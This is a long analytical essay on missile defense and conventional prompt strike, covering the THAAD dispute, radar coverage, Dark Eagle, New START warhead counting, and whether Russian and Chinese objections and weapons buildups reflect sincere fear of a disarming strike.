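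On March 29 Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken publicly urged China to accept a technical briefing. "We realize China may not believe us," he said, according to NDTV, adding that the United States had proposed to go through THAAD's technology and specifications. China refused the next day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, said that THAAD was "not a simple technical issue" but a strategic one, and that it would go far beyond what Korea's defense required, according to The Korea Times' *China snubs US offer of talks on missile shield in S. Korea* (2016).

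China's refusal made Wang's request look insincere, but the refusal may have had other causes. Wang may have wanted a political commitment rather than a briefing, which would have described one battery without limiting later ones. Zhao adds that Chinese officials lacked experience in such talks and felt inferior to the Americans on technical questions. Chinese officials came to believe that Washington knew THAAD harmed China, while American officials came to believe that Beijing knew it was harmless and wanted to divide Washington from Seoul.

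The United States and South Korea announced the THAAD deployment in July 2016. ICAS's *THAAD Deployment in South Korea* reports that many Chinese strategists thought the system was poorly suited to the peninsula's short distances and concluded that it must have another purpose. They were partly right about its limits, because interceptors at the Seongju site, in the southeast, cannot protect Seoul. But the interceptors can help defend southern ports and air bases that American reinforcements would need in a war with North Korea, so the battery had a plausible purpose on the peninsula.

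China put economic pressure on South Korea. CSIS's *China & South Korea End THAAD Dispute* lists retail, tourism, cosmetics and entertainment among the targets. Chinese authorities closed most of the mainland stores of Lotte, the South Korean conglomerate that had provided the land for the THAAD battery. The pressure did not stop the deployment. The first two launchers arrived at Seongju in April 2017 and the other four in September.

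Washington weakened its own assurance during the dispute. While some American officials were telling Beijing that THAAD did not harm China's interests, senior officials threatened to step up the deployment to make China impose more sanctions on North Korea. The threat made sense only if THAAD did harm those interests, and Chinese experts took it as an admission that it did.

South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, wanted to repair relations with China. On October 31, 2017, the two foreign ministries announced an understanding, each in its own words. Seoul said that both sides would bring their exchanges "back on a normal development track", according to DW's *China, South Korea pledge to mend ties* (2017). Beijing said that South Korea recognized China's concerns and made clear that THAAD would not target any third country or harm Chinese security, according to CGTN's *Beijing and Seoul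 agree to 'normalize' ties after THAAD*. China repeated its opposition to the battery, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *South Korea and China work to mend strained relations*, and expressed concern about South Korea's military cooperation with Washington and Tokyo, according to Capital FM (2017).

South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, had told parliament the day before that her government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defense network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These positions became known as the "three noes". Chinese officials treated them as commitments, but Seoul later denied having promised China anything.

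China settled for less than it had demanded, since the battery stayed and the ministries announced no limit on its radar. The three noes dealt with future expansion and alliances. This suggests that Beijing cared about both at least as much as about the six launchers at Seongju, although it may have just taken the best terms it could get. China had refused a briefing on how the existing system worked, but it was willing to restore relations after South Korea ruled out, without a treaty, adding to that system.

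### What could the radar see?

Some Chinese commentators claimed that the radar at Seongju could follow every takeoff and landing in eastern China, or see as far as Central Asia. The Earth's curvature rules out the first claim. A radar at sea level can see an object at height *h* out to a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. For an airliner at 10 kilometers, this is about 360 kilometers. A mountain site and the bending of radar waves in the air might extend it to about 500 kilometers, roughly the distance from Seongju to the nearest part of mainland China. The radar might detect high-flying aircraft at the edge of China, but aircraft taking off or landing there would be far below its horizon.

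Missiles are easier to see because they fly much higher. At a height of 300 kilometers, a missile is above the horizon from almost 2,000 kilometers away. Whether the radar can detect it then depends on the radar's power and the target's size. Zhao, citing a 2017 study by Sankaran and Bryan Fearey at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, says the radar's range is too short to pick up small objects such as warheads over the Chinese interior.

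Wu and other Chinese experts made a more serious argument. They calculated that the radar could observe ICBMs from inland China just after their engines stopped, when the missiles release their warheads and decoys. If the radar could tell warheads from decoys, it could help aim interceptors in Alaska at the warheads. The United States could also use it to study Chinese decoys during peacetime missile tests.

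Frank Rose, the State Department official responsible for arms control, rejected these fears. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he held that THAAD interceptors could not reach Chinese ICBMs bound for the United States and that the radar would not improve American capabilities in the region. The United States already had two similar radars in Japan and other sensors in the Pacific.

Later research mostly supports Rose. Zhao argues that the Chinese calculations rested on a misunderstanding of what a radar needs to distinguish a warhead from a decoy. A US Army advisory board had found that the radar needs enough sensitivity and resolution to detect tiny movements of the target, and Zhao saw no evidence that the AN/TPY-2 could detect them. He still called the Chinese concerns understandable. The radar could track some launches from parts of China, and outsiders could not check exactly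 how much the Pentagon would learn from them.

### Why North Korea made the problem harder

North Korean and Chinese ICBMs would take similar routes to the United States, a problem that a better radar briefing would not have solved. Wu concluded that every missile defense aimed at North Korea would therefore have some capability against Chinese strategic missiles.

The size of the system created a similar difficulty, because a defense just large enough for its stated purpose could also look large enough to stop a weakened Chinese retaliation. At four shots per missile, the homeland system could engage 11 North Korean ICBMs, and North Korea probably had about ten in 2019. China had about 68 ICBM launchers that year, but an American first strike might have left it with no more missiles than North Korea had.

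American officials' one good reply was that Chinese missiles carried better decoys. In 2000 Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the American missile defense program, suggested that the system could defeat North Korea's simple countermeasures but not those of Russia or China. But this difference will shrink if North Korea improves its decoys or acquires better ones from abroad. The United States would then have to learn to defeat advanced decoys to keep defending itself against North Korea, and China would lose some of its protection even if American intentions had not changed.

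Zhao considers one design that might defend against North Korea's missiles without threatening China's. Aircraft or drones near North Korea could carry interceptors that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The interceptors would have a range of about 700 to 900 kilometers, too short to threaten ICBMs deep inside China. But they might be able to hit missiles launched from Chinese submarines in coastal waters, so even this design could weaken China's deterrent.

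The two countries also disagreed about how urgent the threat was. American planners took North Korea's ICBMs seriously before every part had been proven to work. Chinese experts wanted evidence that North Korea had mastered a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. By that standard, the United States was building its homeland defense too early. Russia had made a similar argument about Iran.

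## Why did conventional long-range strike weapons raise the same fear?

Missile defense endangers a country's deterrent only after a first strike has destroyed most of its missiles. Lieber and Press modeled nuclear first strikes, as did Wu, but any American president would have a strong reason not to order a nuclear attack. In 2003 the Pentagon began looking for conventional weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour, an effort that American officials called prompt global strike and later Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS). Russian officials feared that these weapons could destroy some of Russia's missiles without a nuclear explosion.

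### From Trident to Dark Eagle

During the Cold War the United States kept forces near the places where it expected to fight. Afterwards it could no longer predict where it would fight, so the Pentagon wanted to be able to strike from American territory or from the sea, including at targets that might be visible only briefly. In its 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, the Bush administration had already proposed grouping precise conventional weapons with nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021).

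James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, studied the program in detail. Acton (2013), in *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, identified four missions that the Pentagon was considering:

- stopping a new nuclear state, such as North Korea, from using its nuclear weapons
- killing terrorist leaders or disrupting their operations
- destroying antisatellite weapons, particularly China's
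- suppressing the defenses with which China and others could keep American forces out of a war zone

The Pentagon had not chosen among them. In the 2014 interview *Silver Bullet*, Acton recalled a military expert describing CPGS as "a missile looking for a mission".

An obvious way to get a conventional long-range strike weapon was to adapt a nuclear one. In 2006 the Bush administration announced plans to put conventional warheads on some of the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. Members of Congress worried that Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack, and Congress refused to fund the plan.

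The Pentagon then concentrated on boost-glide weapons. A rocket accelerates a glider to at least five times the speed of sound, then releases it to fly through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. A version meant to have global range failed in two flight tests and lost almost all its funding. An Army glider with a planned range of about 8,000 kilometers did better. In 2012 the Pentagon dropped "global" from the mission's name, leaving "prompt strike", so that it could consider shorter-range missiles at sea.

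Officials' reasons for wanting the weapon also changed. Michael Griffin, who ran Pentagon research during Trump's first term, told Congress that Russia and China were building hypersonic weapons and that the United States had nothing to "hold them at risk in a corresponding manner".

The Army and Navy now use the same glider, DefenseScoop reports. The Army's version, Dark Eagle, travels on trucks, and a battery has four launchers with two missiles each. The Army activated a battery in Washington State on December 12, 2025, to give commanders in the Indo-Pacific new options, according to Sweitzer's *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord* (2025). On November 19, 2026, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said the first battery was "fully fielded", about three years late. He would not say when or where this happened, according to Freedom Bunker's *Army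 Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery “Ready To Go” After Three Years Of Delays* (2026).

The Pentagon's testing office did not expect to have enough data to judge how well Dark Eagle works until early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The factory, which also supplies the Navy, can make six or seven missiles a year. The Army wants 48, which would take about seven years even if the Navy took none. The Navy plans to arm three Zumwalt-class destroyers first and Virginia-class submarines later, but work on the destroyers is two years behind schedule, according to Naval Today's *GAO* (2026).

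### Could Russia mistake one for a nuclear missile?

A conventional Trident would have launched from the same submarine, on the same rocket and along the same kind of arc as a nuclear one, so Russian radar operators could not have told them apart. Specialists call this warhead ambiguity, and it dominated the debate in Congress.

The Obama administration argued that gliders would reduce the problem because they do not fly like ballistic missiles. Acton thought they would solve that problem but create another. Satellites would detect the launch, but the glider would fly at only 30 to 40 kilometers, too low for early-warning radars to follow. By the horizon formula applied to the radar in South Korea, a radar at sea level could detect a glider at 35 kilometers only within about 670 kilometers. At an assumed speed of 3 kilometers per second, the glider would cover that distance in less than four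 minutes. A ballistic missile at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers is above the radar's horizon from more than 3,500 kilometers away.

Russia would therefore know that the United States had launched something, but not where it was going. At an event summarized by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2013), Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, said Russia might no longer be able to count on launching its missiles on warning. In 2000 Clinton's negotiators had cited that ability as a reason for Russia not to fear a small missile defense. Arbatov also said the United States might arm the gliders with nuclear warheads, so Russia could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one and respond with nuclear weapons.

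A country could also misread the purpose of an attack. China reportedly uses one command system for both its nuclear missiles and its conventional anti-ship missiles. If the United States struck that system to protect an aircraft carrier, Chinese leaders might conclude that the attack was meant to disable their nuclear forces.

In his longer report, *Silver Bullet?* (2013), Acton judged that warhead ambiguity was a real risk but not the most serious one. That seems right for an attack with a few missiles, since a government that sees two or three launches has little reason to think it is about to lose its whole arsenal, though it might reasonably fear for its leaders.

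### Could conventional weapons destroy nuclear forces?

American officials mostly discussed the risk that a conventional missile would be mistaken for a nuclear one, while Russian officials mostly worried that CPGS could destroy their nuclear weapons. In *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Russia's Nuclear Forces*, Acton (2013) examined that second possibility separately for silos and mobile launchers.

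A Russian SS-18 missile stands in a tube with a radius of 2.95 meters, under a door about a meter thick. Acton calculated that a fast conventional penetrator might go through 30 or 40 meters of concrete, so a direct hit would get through the door and destroy the missile. A near miss would be less certain to destroy it, because the weapon could carry only a small amount of explosive. He estimated that for a 90 percent chance of success, half of all shots would have to land within about 3 meters of the aim point.

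The usual formula for such a shot is P = 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²), where C is the accuracy and R the greatest distance at which a miss still destroys the target. Acton's estimate implies an R of about 5.5 meters. With that figure, a small loss of accuracy matters a great deal:

| Accuracy | Chance that one weapon destroys the missile | Weapons needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 meters | 90% | 1 |
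| 5 meters | 56% | 3 |
| 10 meters | 19% | About 11 |

Satellite navigation might provide 3-meter accuracy in good conditions, but Russia would try to jam the signal. A penetrator that hits the ground much faster than 1,000 meters per second may bend or break, so the weapon would have to slow down near its target, where Russian air defenses could shoot at it. Acton concluded that there were good reasons to doubt that CPGS could seriously threaten Russian silos.

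His result did not cover the rest of the American arsenal. Evgeny Miasnikov, a Russian analyst, argued that other conventional weapons, such as cruise missiles carrying shaped charges, might also destroy silos and that specialists had to examine each type separately. Acton agreed, and found that America's largest bunker-busting bomb would probably be more effective against a silo than an equally accurate CPGS penetrator, although a bomber would have to get through Russian air defenses to drop it. Russian and Chinese fears extended to cruise missiles and bombs, so assurances about CPGS alone could not have resolved them.

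Mobile launchers are harder to hit. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States flew 1,460 sorties against Iraqi Scud missiles and related targets without a confirmed kill. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers per hour can be 20 kilometers away half an hour after it is found, so the attacker has to keep tracking it. Aircraft could do this, but Russia would try to shoot them down, and any that could survive over the area might as well carry the bombs themselves.

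Satellites with radar offered a better way to track launchers. A committee of the National Academies thought a planned American network, the Space Radar, would make finding mobile targets "relatively reliable", but the United States canceled the program in 2008. Acton therefore thought Russia's mobile missiles were fairly safe once they had left their bases, though he said the number of satellites required was not entirely unattainable. Launching satellites has become much cheaper since 2013, so this part of his assessment is the most likely to be out of date. Both his assessment and Sankaran's finding that interceptors in Europe could not catch Russian missiles depended on the absence of a sensor network.

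Command posts are the most worrying targets because an attacker would need to hit so few of them. A force of 48 missiles is far too small to destroy Russia's silos, but it could threaten a few headquarters. Arbatov said that Russians would see gliders as an ideal weapon for decapitation, meaning an attack on the leaders who could order retaliation. However, a deeply buried bunker might survive a conventional penetrator, and an attacker could not be sure that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation.

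The two governments also imagined different attacks. Acton thought Russian planners feared a surprise attack in peacetime, with the jammers off and the mobile missiles in their garrisons. American planners would have to assume that Russia was already on alert. Podvig had made a similar objection to Lieber and Press's scenario of a surprise nuclear attack. In a conventional war, American strikes could also destroy Russian missiles and radars gradually, without any single strike seeming serious enough to justify a nuclear reply.

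China was in a more awkward position because it had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If conventional weapons destroyed some of its missiles, Chinese leaders would have to break the promise or risk losing more of them. Their fears also extended to conventional war. Acton described how China might attack American navigation satellites to protect its coastal defenses from CPGS, and how the United States might strike China's antisatellite weapons early to prevent this, which would give each side a reason to attack first.

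### Would missile defense finish the job?

In 2007 Anatoly Antonov, a senior Russian diplomat, said that prompt global strike, "when combined with global missile defense", was a means of seeking political and strategic domination. This was the familiar fear that the United States could strike first and then use missile defenses to stop the retaliation, except that the first strike would be conventional.

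The United States has so far bought too few of these weapons to justify that fear. If all 48 of the Army's planned missiles reached Russian silos with 3-meter accuracy, they would destroy about 43 missiles. Under New START, Russia could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so the 44 homeland interceptors would still face hundreds of warheads.

The same attack would have hurt China more. China had about 68 ICBM launchers in 2019, and losing 43 would have left 25. If each of those had fired one warhead without decoys, about eight warheads would have got past the interceptors on average, under the assumptions used earlier for the homeland system. That would still have been a terrible retaliation, but the strike and the interceptors together would have come much closer to preventing retaliation by China than by Russia.

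These calculations overstate Dark Eagle's capability, because it could not reach many of the silos. Lozano has given its range as 3,500 kilometers, according to TWZ, a defense news site, while the Congressional Research Service puts it at about 2,800. Even with the longer range, a missile fired from London could reach the base at Vypolzovo but not the silos in Siberia. China's silo field near Yumen is about 5,500 kilometers from Guam, also out of range. The United States could move launchers closer or use ships. *Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) maps the ranges from Germany to Russia's western ICBMs.

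The Russian argument was stronger as a forecast, because Antonov did not know in 2007 how many conventional missiles the United States would eventually build and had no treaty limit on interceptors to rely on. Acton warned in 2013 that Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS) could replace missile defense as the main irritant in US-Russian relations. He saw little evidence that Washington wanted CPGS for use against Russian or Chinese nuclear forces. He thought Washington should address the fear anyway, since a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may use them first.

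### What Washington offered

American officials said CPGS would be a "niche" capability, with a small number of weapons for a few critical targets. The Obama administration said it would not destabilize nuclear relations with Russia and China. When officials discussed attacking another country's nuclear weapons, they identified only North Korea, a nuclear-armed Iran, and unnamed "rogue states" and "regional adversaries" as targets.

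Officials also pointed to the gliders' distinctive flight path. Acton listed six features that could make CPGS less dangerous in a crisis. The weapons that the United States has since built have more of them than a conventional Trident would have had:

| Feature | Conventional Trident | Army and Navy gliders |
|---|---|---|
| Based apart from nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Rocket with no nuclear history | No | Yes |
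| Flight path unlike a nuclear missile's | No | Yes |
| Predictable flight path | Largely | No |
| Radars can follow it in mid-flight | Yes | No |
| Small numbers | Yes | So far |

The first three features help an observer recognize a conventional weapon, but they don't reassure a government that recognizes it correctly and fears it is heading for a silo or a command post.

Acton proposed letting Russian inspectors confirm that the warheads were conventional, but this was his idea and not an American offer. He also wanted the United States and Russia to study the threat to silos together, if necessary by detonating a weapon beside a model silo door. Neither Russia nor China was eager for such talks. Moscow was focused on a legal limit on missile defense, and Beijing had not accepted repeated American invitations to discuss strategic deterrence.

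### The New START clause

Russia did obtain one binding rule on conventional warheads. It had at first opposed allowing them on long-range ballistic missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), but New START permitted them. In the preamble of the treaty, whose full title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the two governments declared themselves "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability". (SLBMs are submarine-launched ballistic missiles.)

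The practical restriction was in Article III, not in the sentence itself, which limited nothing. Article III counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed ballistic missile as a warhead, whatever it contained. A conventional warhead thus took up one of the 1,550 places available for nuclear ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) confirms. This simplified inspections, because inspectors could count warheads without working out which were nuclear. It also discouraged the United States from putting a large conventional force on Tridents or ICBMs, since at the limit it would have had to give up one nuclear warhead for each conventional one.

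The rule did not settle how to treat gliders. Acton said in 2014 that the two governments agreed on counting some conventional weapons but disagreed about others. Under Article V, either government could raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but the other did not have to agree to limit it. Acton favored counting all CPGS weapons in a future treaty. Arbatov replied that this would not solve the problem of warning time. He was right that counting gliders would not make them arrive any later, although a low limit would restrict how many could arrive.

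New START expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. When Lozano announced nine months later that Dark Eagle was ready, Russia no longer had a treaty under which it could ask to count the weapon.

### Why the missing mission mattered

American officials usually described CPGS by the kind of target it could hit: distant, heavily defended, fleeting or urgent. Russian mobile missiles and Chinese command posts fit that description at least as well as a terrorist's car does. Officials could say they did not intend to attack such targets, but their description of the weapon did not exclude them.

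The Pentagon could have made a more convincing promise if it had chosen a mission, because each mission calls for a different weapon. A missile with a range of less than 1,500 kilometers, launched from nearby ships or aircraft, could cover North Korea but could not reach silos deep inside Russia or China. If the Pentagon had wanted CPGS only for North Korea, it could have accepted a limit on range, which rivals could have checked against flight tests. But an attack on Chinese antisatellite weapons might require a range of several thousand kilometers, surprise and the ability to get through strong defenses, all of which would also help in an attack on nuclear forces.

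Washington kept both missions open, and with them the more threatening design. It also could not tell China that CPGS was meant only for rogue states, as it said about missile defense, because two of the four possible missions were largely about China. At most, it could promise Beijing that it would attack China's anti-satellite weapons and coastal defenses but spare its nuclear missiles, some of which shared a command system with conventional missiles.

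Even the North Korean mission involved finding and destroying a country's nuclear missiles before it could fire them. That is a small disarming first strike, and the satellites and targeting methods developed for it could be useful against a larger arsenal. The Bulgarian news article *С тригодишно закъснение*, citing Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command asked for Dark Eagle in April 2026 for possible use against Iranian ballistic missile launchers. This was close to what American officials had said CPGS was for. But Lozano, explaining the weapon's range to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, said it could hit Tehran from Qatar, Moscow from London and mainland China from Guam.

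## Were the objections sincere, and what did Russia and China build?

For two decades Russia and China told Washington that its missile defenses threatened their nuclear deterrents. They may have meant it, but the complaint was also useful. Moscow could use it to divide NATO over the European sites, Beijing to pressure South Korea over THAAD, and both to justify weapons they wanted for other reasons.

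Russian and Chinese leaders could have both feared American missile defense and used it as a pretext for buying weapons, since a general who worries about interceptors will also mention them when he asks for money. Leaders who were afraid would probably discuss the danger in private and buy weapons that could survive a first strike or get past a defense, and their officers would write about the danger in journals that few foreigners read. If the leaders only needed a pretext, they would probably complain mostly to foreigners and buy what they would have bought anyway.

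### What they said in private and at home

Neither government has released what would be the best evidence of sincerity, records of Putin or China's leader Xi Jinping discussing missile defense with his own advisers. The American notes of Putin's talks with Bush are mixed evidence, since he mentioned no danger to Russia in 2001 but did in 2008. His view may have changed as the Polish and Czech sites came closer to construction, but he was also bargaining with Bush and may not have been candid.

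A Soviet military appraisal from 1972 gives an idea of what better evidence would look like. According to Gallagher and Sankaran's *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, it listed two American anti-satellite weapons as active. The United States had canceled one and, in 1970, put the other on standby, a step some American officials had hoped Moscow would take as a sign of restraint. The Soviet officers were wrong, but they probably believed what they wrote.

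For the years since 2001, the closest substitute is what Russian and Chinese specialists have published in their own languages. In *Chinese and Russian perceptions of and responses to U.S. military activities* (2022), Blanc and four colleagues at RAND chose ten American actions involving space, including Reagan's 1983 missile defense plan and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They searched Russian and Chinese government publications, military journals, academic reports and domestic news media for reactions to each, and compared the reactions over time.

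According to Payload's *Rand Releases Adversary Perception Report*, the sources RAND reviewed covered two decades and showed "a sustained perception" that American military activities in space were threatening and hostile. The researchers also tried, "to the extent possible", to judge whether the writers of those sources meant what they said.

The study provides only limited evidence of whether the objections were sincere, and it cannot show what Putin or Xi believed. Many of the Russian items in its bibliography come from *Red Star*, the Defense Ministry's newspaper, or from the ministry's journal *Military Thought*. An officer writing there may be repeating the official line or arguing for his own budget, and Chinese military journals have the same problem. The study does show that both countries made the complaint at home as well as abroad. The subject also predates the American withdrawal,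 since *Red Star* ran an article on Clinton's missile defense program in 1998.

*Congested & Contested* (Savage 2022), an activist's critical summary of the RAND study, adds that Chinese publications hardly covered some of the ten events RAND chose but published a good deal about others it had not chosen. This is weak evidence that the writers were following their own interests rather than taking part in a coordinated campaign.

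Russian specialists did not always support their government's complaints. Yesin and Savostyanov had played down the European system in a Russian military newspaper. RAND's *Exploring Factors for U.S.-Russia Crisis Stability in Space* reports that some other Russian analysts speculate about American plans to use space for a disarming attack. Russian professional writing is therefore stronger evidence of a fear of what American forces might become than of a fear of the particular sites that Moscow denounced.

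Some American experts think Beijing knows that the defenses are harmless. Zhao, in Zhao and Stefanovich, calls this perception inaccurate. He says Chinese experts' concerns "may be misplaced" but that they truly believe them.

The technical literature he cites supports him. Chinese engineers have calculated how well infrared satellites could detect an intercontinental glider, which suggests that they take future American tracking seriously. Some Chinese experts also believe that the United States is arming ICBMs with conventional warheads, an option that American leaders considered and rejected. This belief seems sincere, since a propagandist had plenty of real American programs to criticize. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes a later RAND study of Chinese defense writing that likewise found "inflated threat perceptions of the United States" among China's leaders.

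However, the experts may not know why their government is building more weapons. Zhao has since written that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about China's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor. If so, their sincerity is weak evidence of Xi's reasons.

### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

On March 1, 2018, Putin told Russia's parliament that the United States had ignored Russian objections when it left the ABM Treaty, and that new weapons were Russia's response. The best known were the Avangard glide vehicle, the Sarmat heavy ICBM, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo.

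All four could get around the American interceptors in Alaska and California, which hit warheads in space. Avangard glides through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which those interceptors work. Burevestnik would fly low and, with a nuclear engine, could take a long detour around radars and air defenses. Poseidon would cross the ocean under water. Sarmat would carry about ten warheads, so a few surviving missiles could overwhelm a small defense. The designs fit Putin's explanation well, but their histories fit it less well:

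| Weapon | Older roots | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Soviet work on gliders in the 1980s | 12 in service, on Soviet-era SS-19 missiles |
| Sarmat | Replacement for the Soviet SS-18 | Successful test in May; none in service at that time |
| Burevestnik | An American project of the early 1960s for a similar missile | Tested in 2025; no confirmed deployment |
| Poseidon | A Soviet plan of the early 1950s for a giant nuclear torpedo | Tested in 2025; no confirmed deployment |

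Avangard's origins only partly support Putin's account. Soviet designers began work on gliders long before Bush left the treaty, so the withdrawal cannot have been the original cause. But Reagan was promising a shield against Soviet missiles at the time, and Moscow was interested enough in getting past American defenses to fund the work before the US withdrew.

Even if the ABM Treaty had survived, Russia would have needed something like Sarmat to replace its current SS-18s, which date from 1988. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes Sarmat as part of a decades-long program to replace every Soviet-era nuclear system. Russia first planned to introduce the missile in 2018, but years of delays and failed tests followed. The launch in May 2026 was the first known success since April 2022.

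Russian strategic nuclear forces (2026), Podvig's website, reports that Russia was converting six silos for Sarmat and apparently plans to deploy 46 missiles. With ten warheads each, they would carry 460, compared with 400 on the current 40 SS-18s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A government that expected American defenses to grow a great deal would probably have wanted a bigger increase. The site's list of posts shows no second Sarmat test by mid-October, but it does show an "attempted" launch in September, probably of Avangard.

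The 12 Avangards carry one warhead each, about 1 percent of the 1,092 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles. They are a useful precaution in case American interceptors improve faster than Russian decoys, but if Russia had thought its other 1,080 warheads were about to become useless, it would have built more than 12 Avangards in seven years.

Burevestnik and Poseidon add even less to Russia's ability to retaliate. *Signal and Substance*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, judges that they remain years from credible service. Yet the Carnegie Endowment notes that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, and that Putin seemed more interested in testing these two and in deploying the Oreshnik, a medium-range missile. Prestige explains his priorities better than fear for his second-strike capability. If that had mainly driven him,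 he should have put ordinary submarines and mobile missiles first, even if the exotic weapons took no money from them.

In 2018 Putin also showed a weapon that attracted less attention, a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet that is designed to blind imaging satellites. Mezey reports in *Russian and Chinese strategic missile defense* that Russia has stationed it near bases for mobile ICBMs, which suggests that it is meant to keep American satellites from finding the launchers. Acton had judged those launchers fairly safe, partly because the United States lacked satellites to track them. Peresvet is of little use for threatening Poland or in a dispute over European bases, so it is some of the better evidence that the Russian military does worry about a disarming strike.

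### Defenses of their own

Russia and China were developing their own missile defenses while they objected to American ones. Russia has 68 interceptors around Moscow, more than the 44 in the American homeland system. The Russian interceptors have a much shorter range and until recently carried only nuclear warheads. The ABM Treaty allowed such a defense, so Russia broke no promise by keeping it.

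The Moscow system also shows that Soviet officials understood the limits of missile defense. According to Mezey, the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev described it in 1985, before it entered service, as able to protect against one or two modern ICBMs and up to 35 intermediate-range missiles. The plan then called for 84 interceptors. People who expected so little from 84 nuclear-armed interceptors next to the city they were defending can hardly have thought that 44 non-nuclear ones in Alaska and California would stop a full Russian attack. They could still have worried that the American system would stop the few Russian missiles left after a US first strike, or that later interceptors would be better.

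Russia is planning a three-layer replacement. The outermost interceptors would have a range of 1,500 kilometers. The innermost, which Russia began deploying in 2018, reportedly reach 350 kilometers, which might be far enough to also cover ICBM bases about 200 kilometers from Moscow. A newer mobile system, the S-500, reached its first regiment in 2021. The Defense Ministry claimed in 2024 that the S-500 had hit a target resembling an ICBM warhead. Ten more units were due in 2022 but had not arrived by 2024.

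Russian military writers say these defenses should protect the country's leaders and its nuclear forces. Mezey traces their thinking to the American air campaigns since 1991, which convinced them that a war might begin with a mass attack by aircraft and conventional missiles. The writers often cite the American prompt strike program as a reason for building defenses. Russia reorganized its air force around this danger in 2015, an expensive step it probably would not have taken just to support a diplomatic complaint.

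China's interest in missile defense began in 1964, when Mao ordered research on interceptors, lasers and radars. The program produced no working system. Beijing started again after Reagan's announcement in 1983, and in the mid-1990s the military began a ten-year effort to develop its own interceptors and warning satellites. During those years, China publicly opposed American missile defenses.

Most Chinese experts now favor a layered but limited defense of important places, which probably include Beijing, command centers and missile fields. Zhao and Stefanovich suggest that China may have put its new silos close together partly to make them easier to defend. Such a defense would mainly protect the ability to retaliate, like the interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed around silos.

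Russian and Chinese diplomats are hypocritical when they condemn missile defense in general, but their objections to American defenses may still be sincere. A government that pays for interceptors presumably thinks they can work, which gives it more reason to fear those of a richer rival. China's program also weakens Beijing's case, because Beijing once had nothing to lose from an agreement to limit missile defense and now has its own programs to protect. Zhao thinks China wants to keep its options open and may therefore hesitate to negotiate limits, although reciprocal American limits could change its mind.

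### How China's arsenal grew

The arsenal changed little for most of the period. An overview by the Federation of American Scientists in the mid-2000s estimated about 200 warheads, half as many as specialists had previously thought. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, collect the later American figures and add their own:

| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads |
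|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s (Pentagon) |
| 2022 | Over 400 (Pentagon) |
| 2023 | Over 500 (Pentagon) |
| 2024 | Over 600 (Pentagon) |
| 2026 | About 620 (Kristensen and colleagues) |
| 2030, projected | Over 1,000 (Pentagon) |

The Pentagon's figure for 2020 may be too low, since Zhao put the total near 320 that year. The arsenal roughly tripled in six years if the Pentagon's figure is right, or doubled if Zhao's is, and growth slowed toward the end of that period. To reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year.

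These counts are a better guide to how many warheads China has produced than to how many it could launch at short notice, because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to missiles that China is still deploying in new silos. They also point out that even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once projected for 2035, would be less than half the American stockpile.

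American forecasts of China's arsenal have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020. Both forecasts were far too high. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes him in arguing that the Pentagon underestimates China. Cotton's remark is true of some recent estimates, but not of the older ones.

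The 1999 forecast is a useful comparison because American analysts made it while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The United States then left the treaty and built its whole homeland missile defense system, yet in 2020 China had fewer warheads than the analysts had expected. China's arsenal began to grow rapidly after the number of American interceptors had stopped rising, which is evidence against the view that the withdrawal caused the buildup.

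The delay between the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and China's buildup does not rule out a connection. China was much poorer in 2002 than in 2020, and a government can worry about a threat for years before it can afford a response. New missiles also take a long time to develop. China put several smaller warheads on the DF-5B, a version of an old liquid-fuel ICBM that had carried a single large warhead. It built three fields with hundreds of silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in its north and west, and began replacing its submarines' missiles with the longer-range JL-3.

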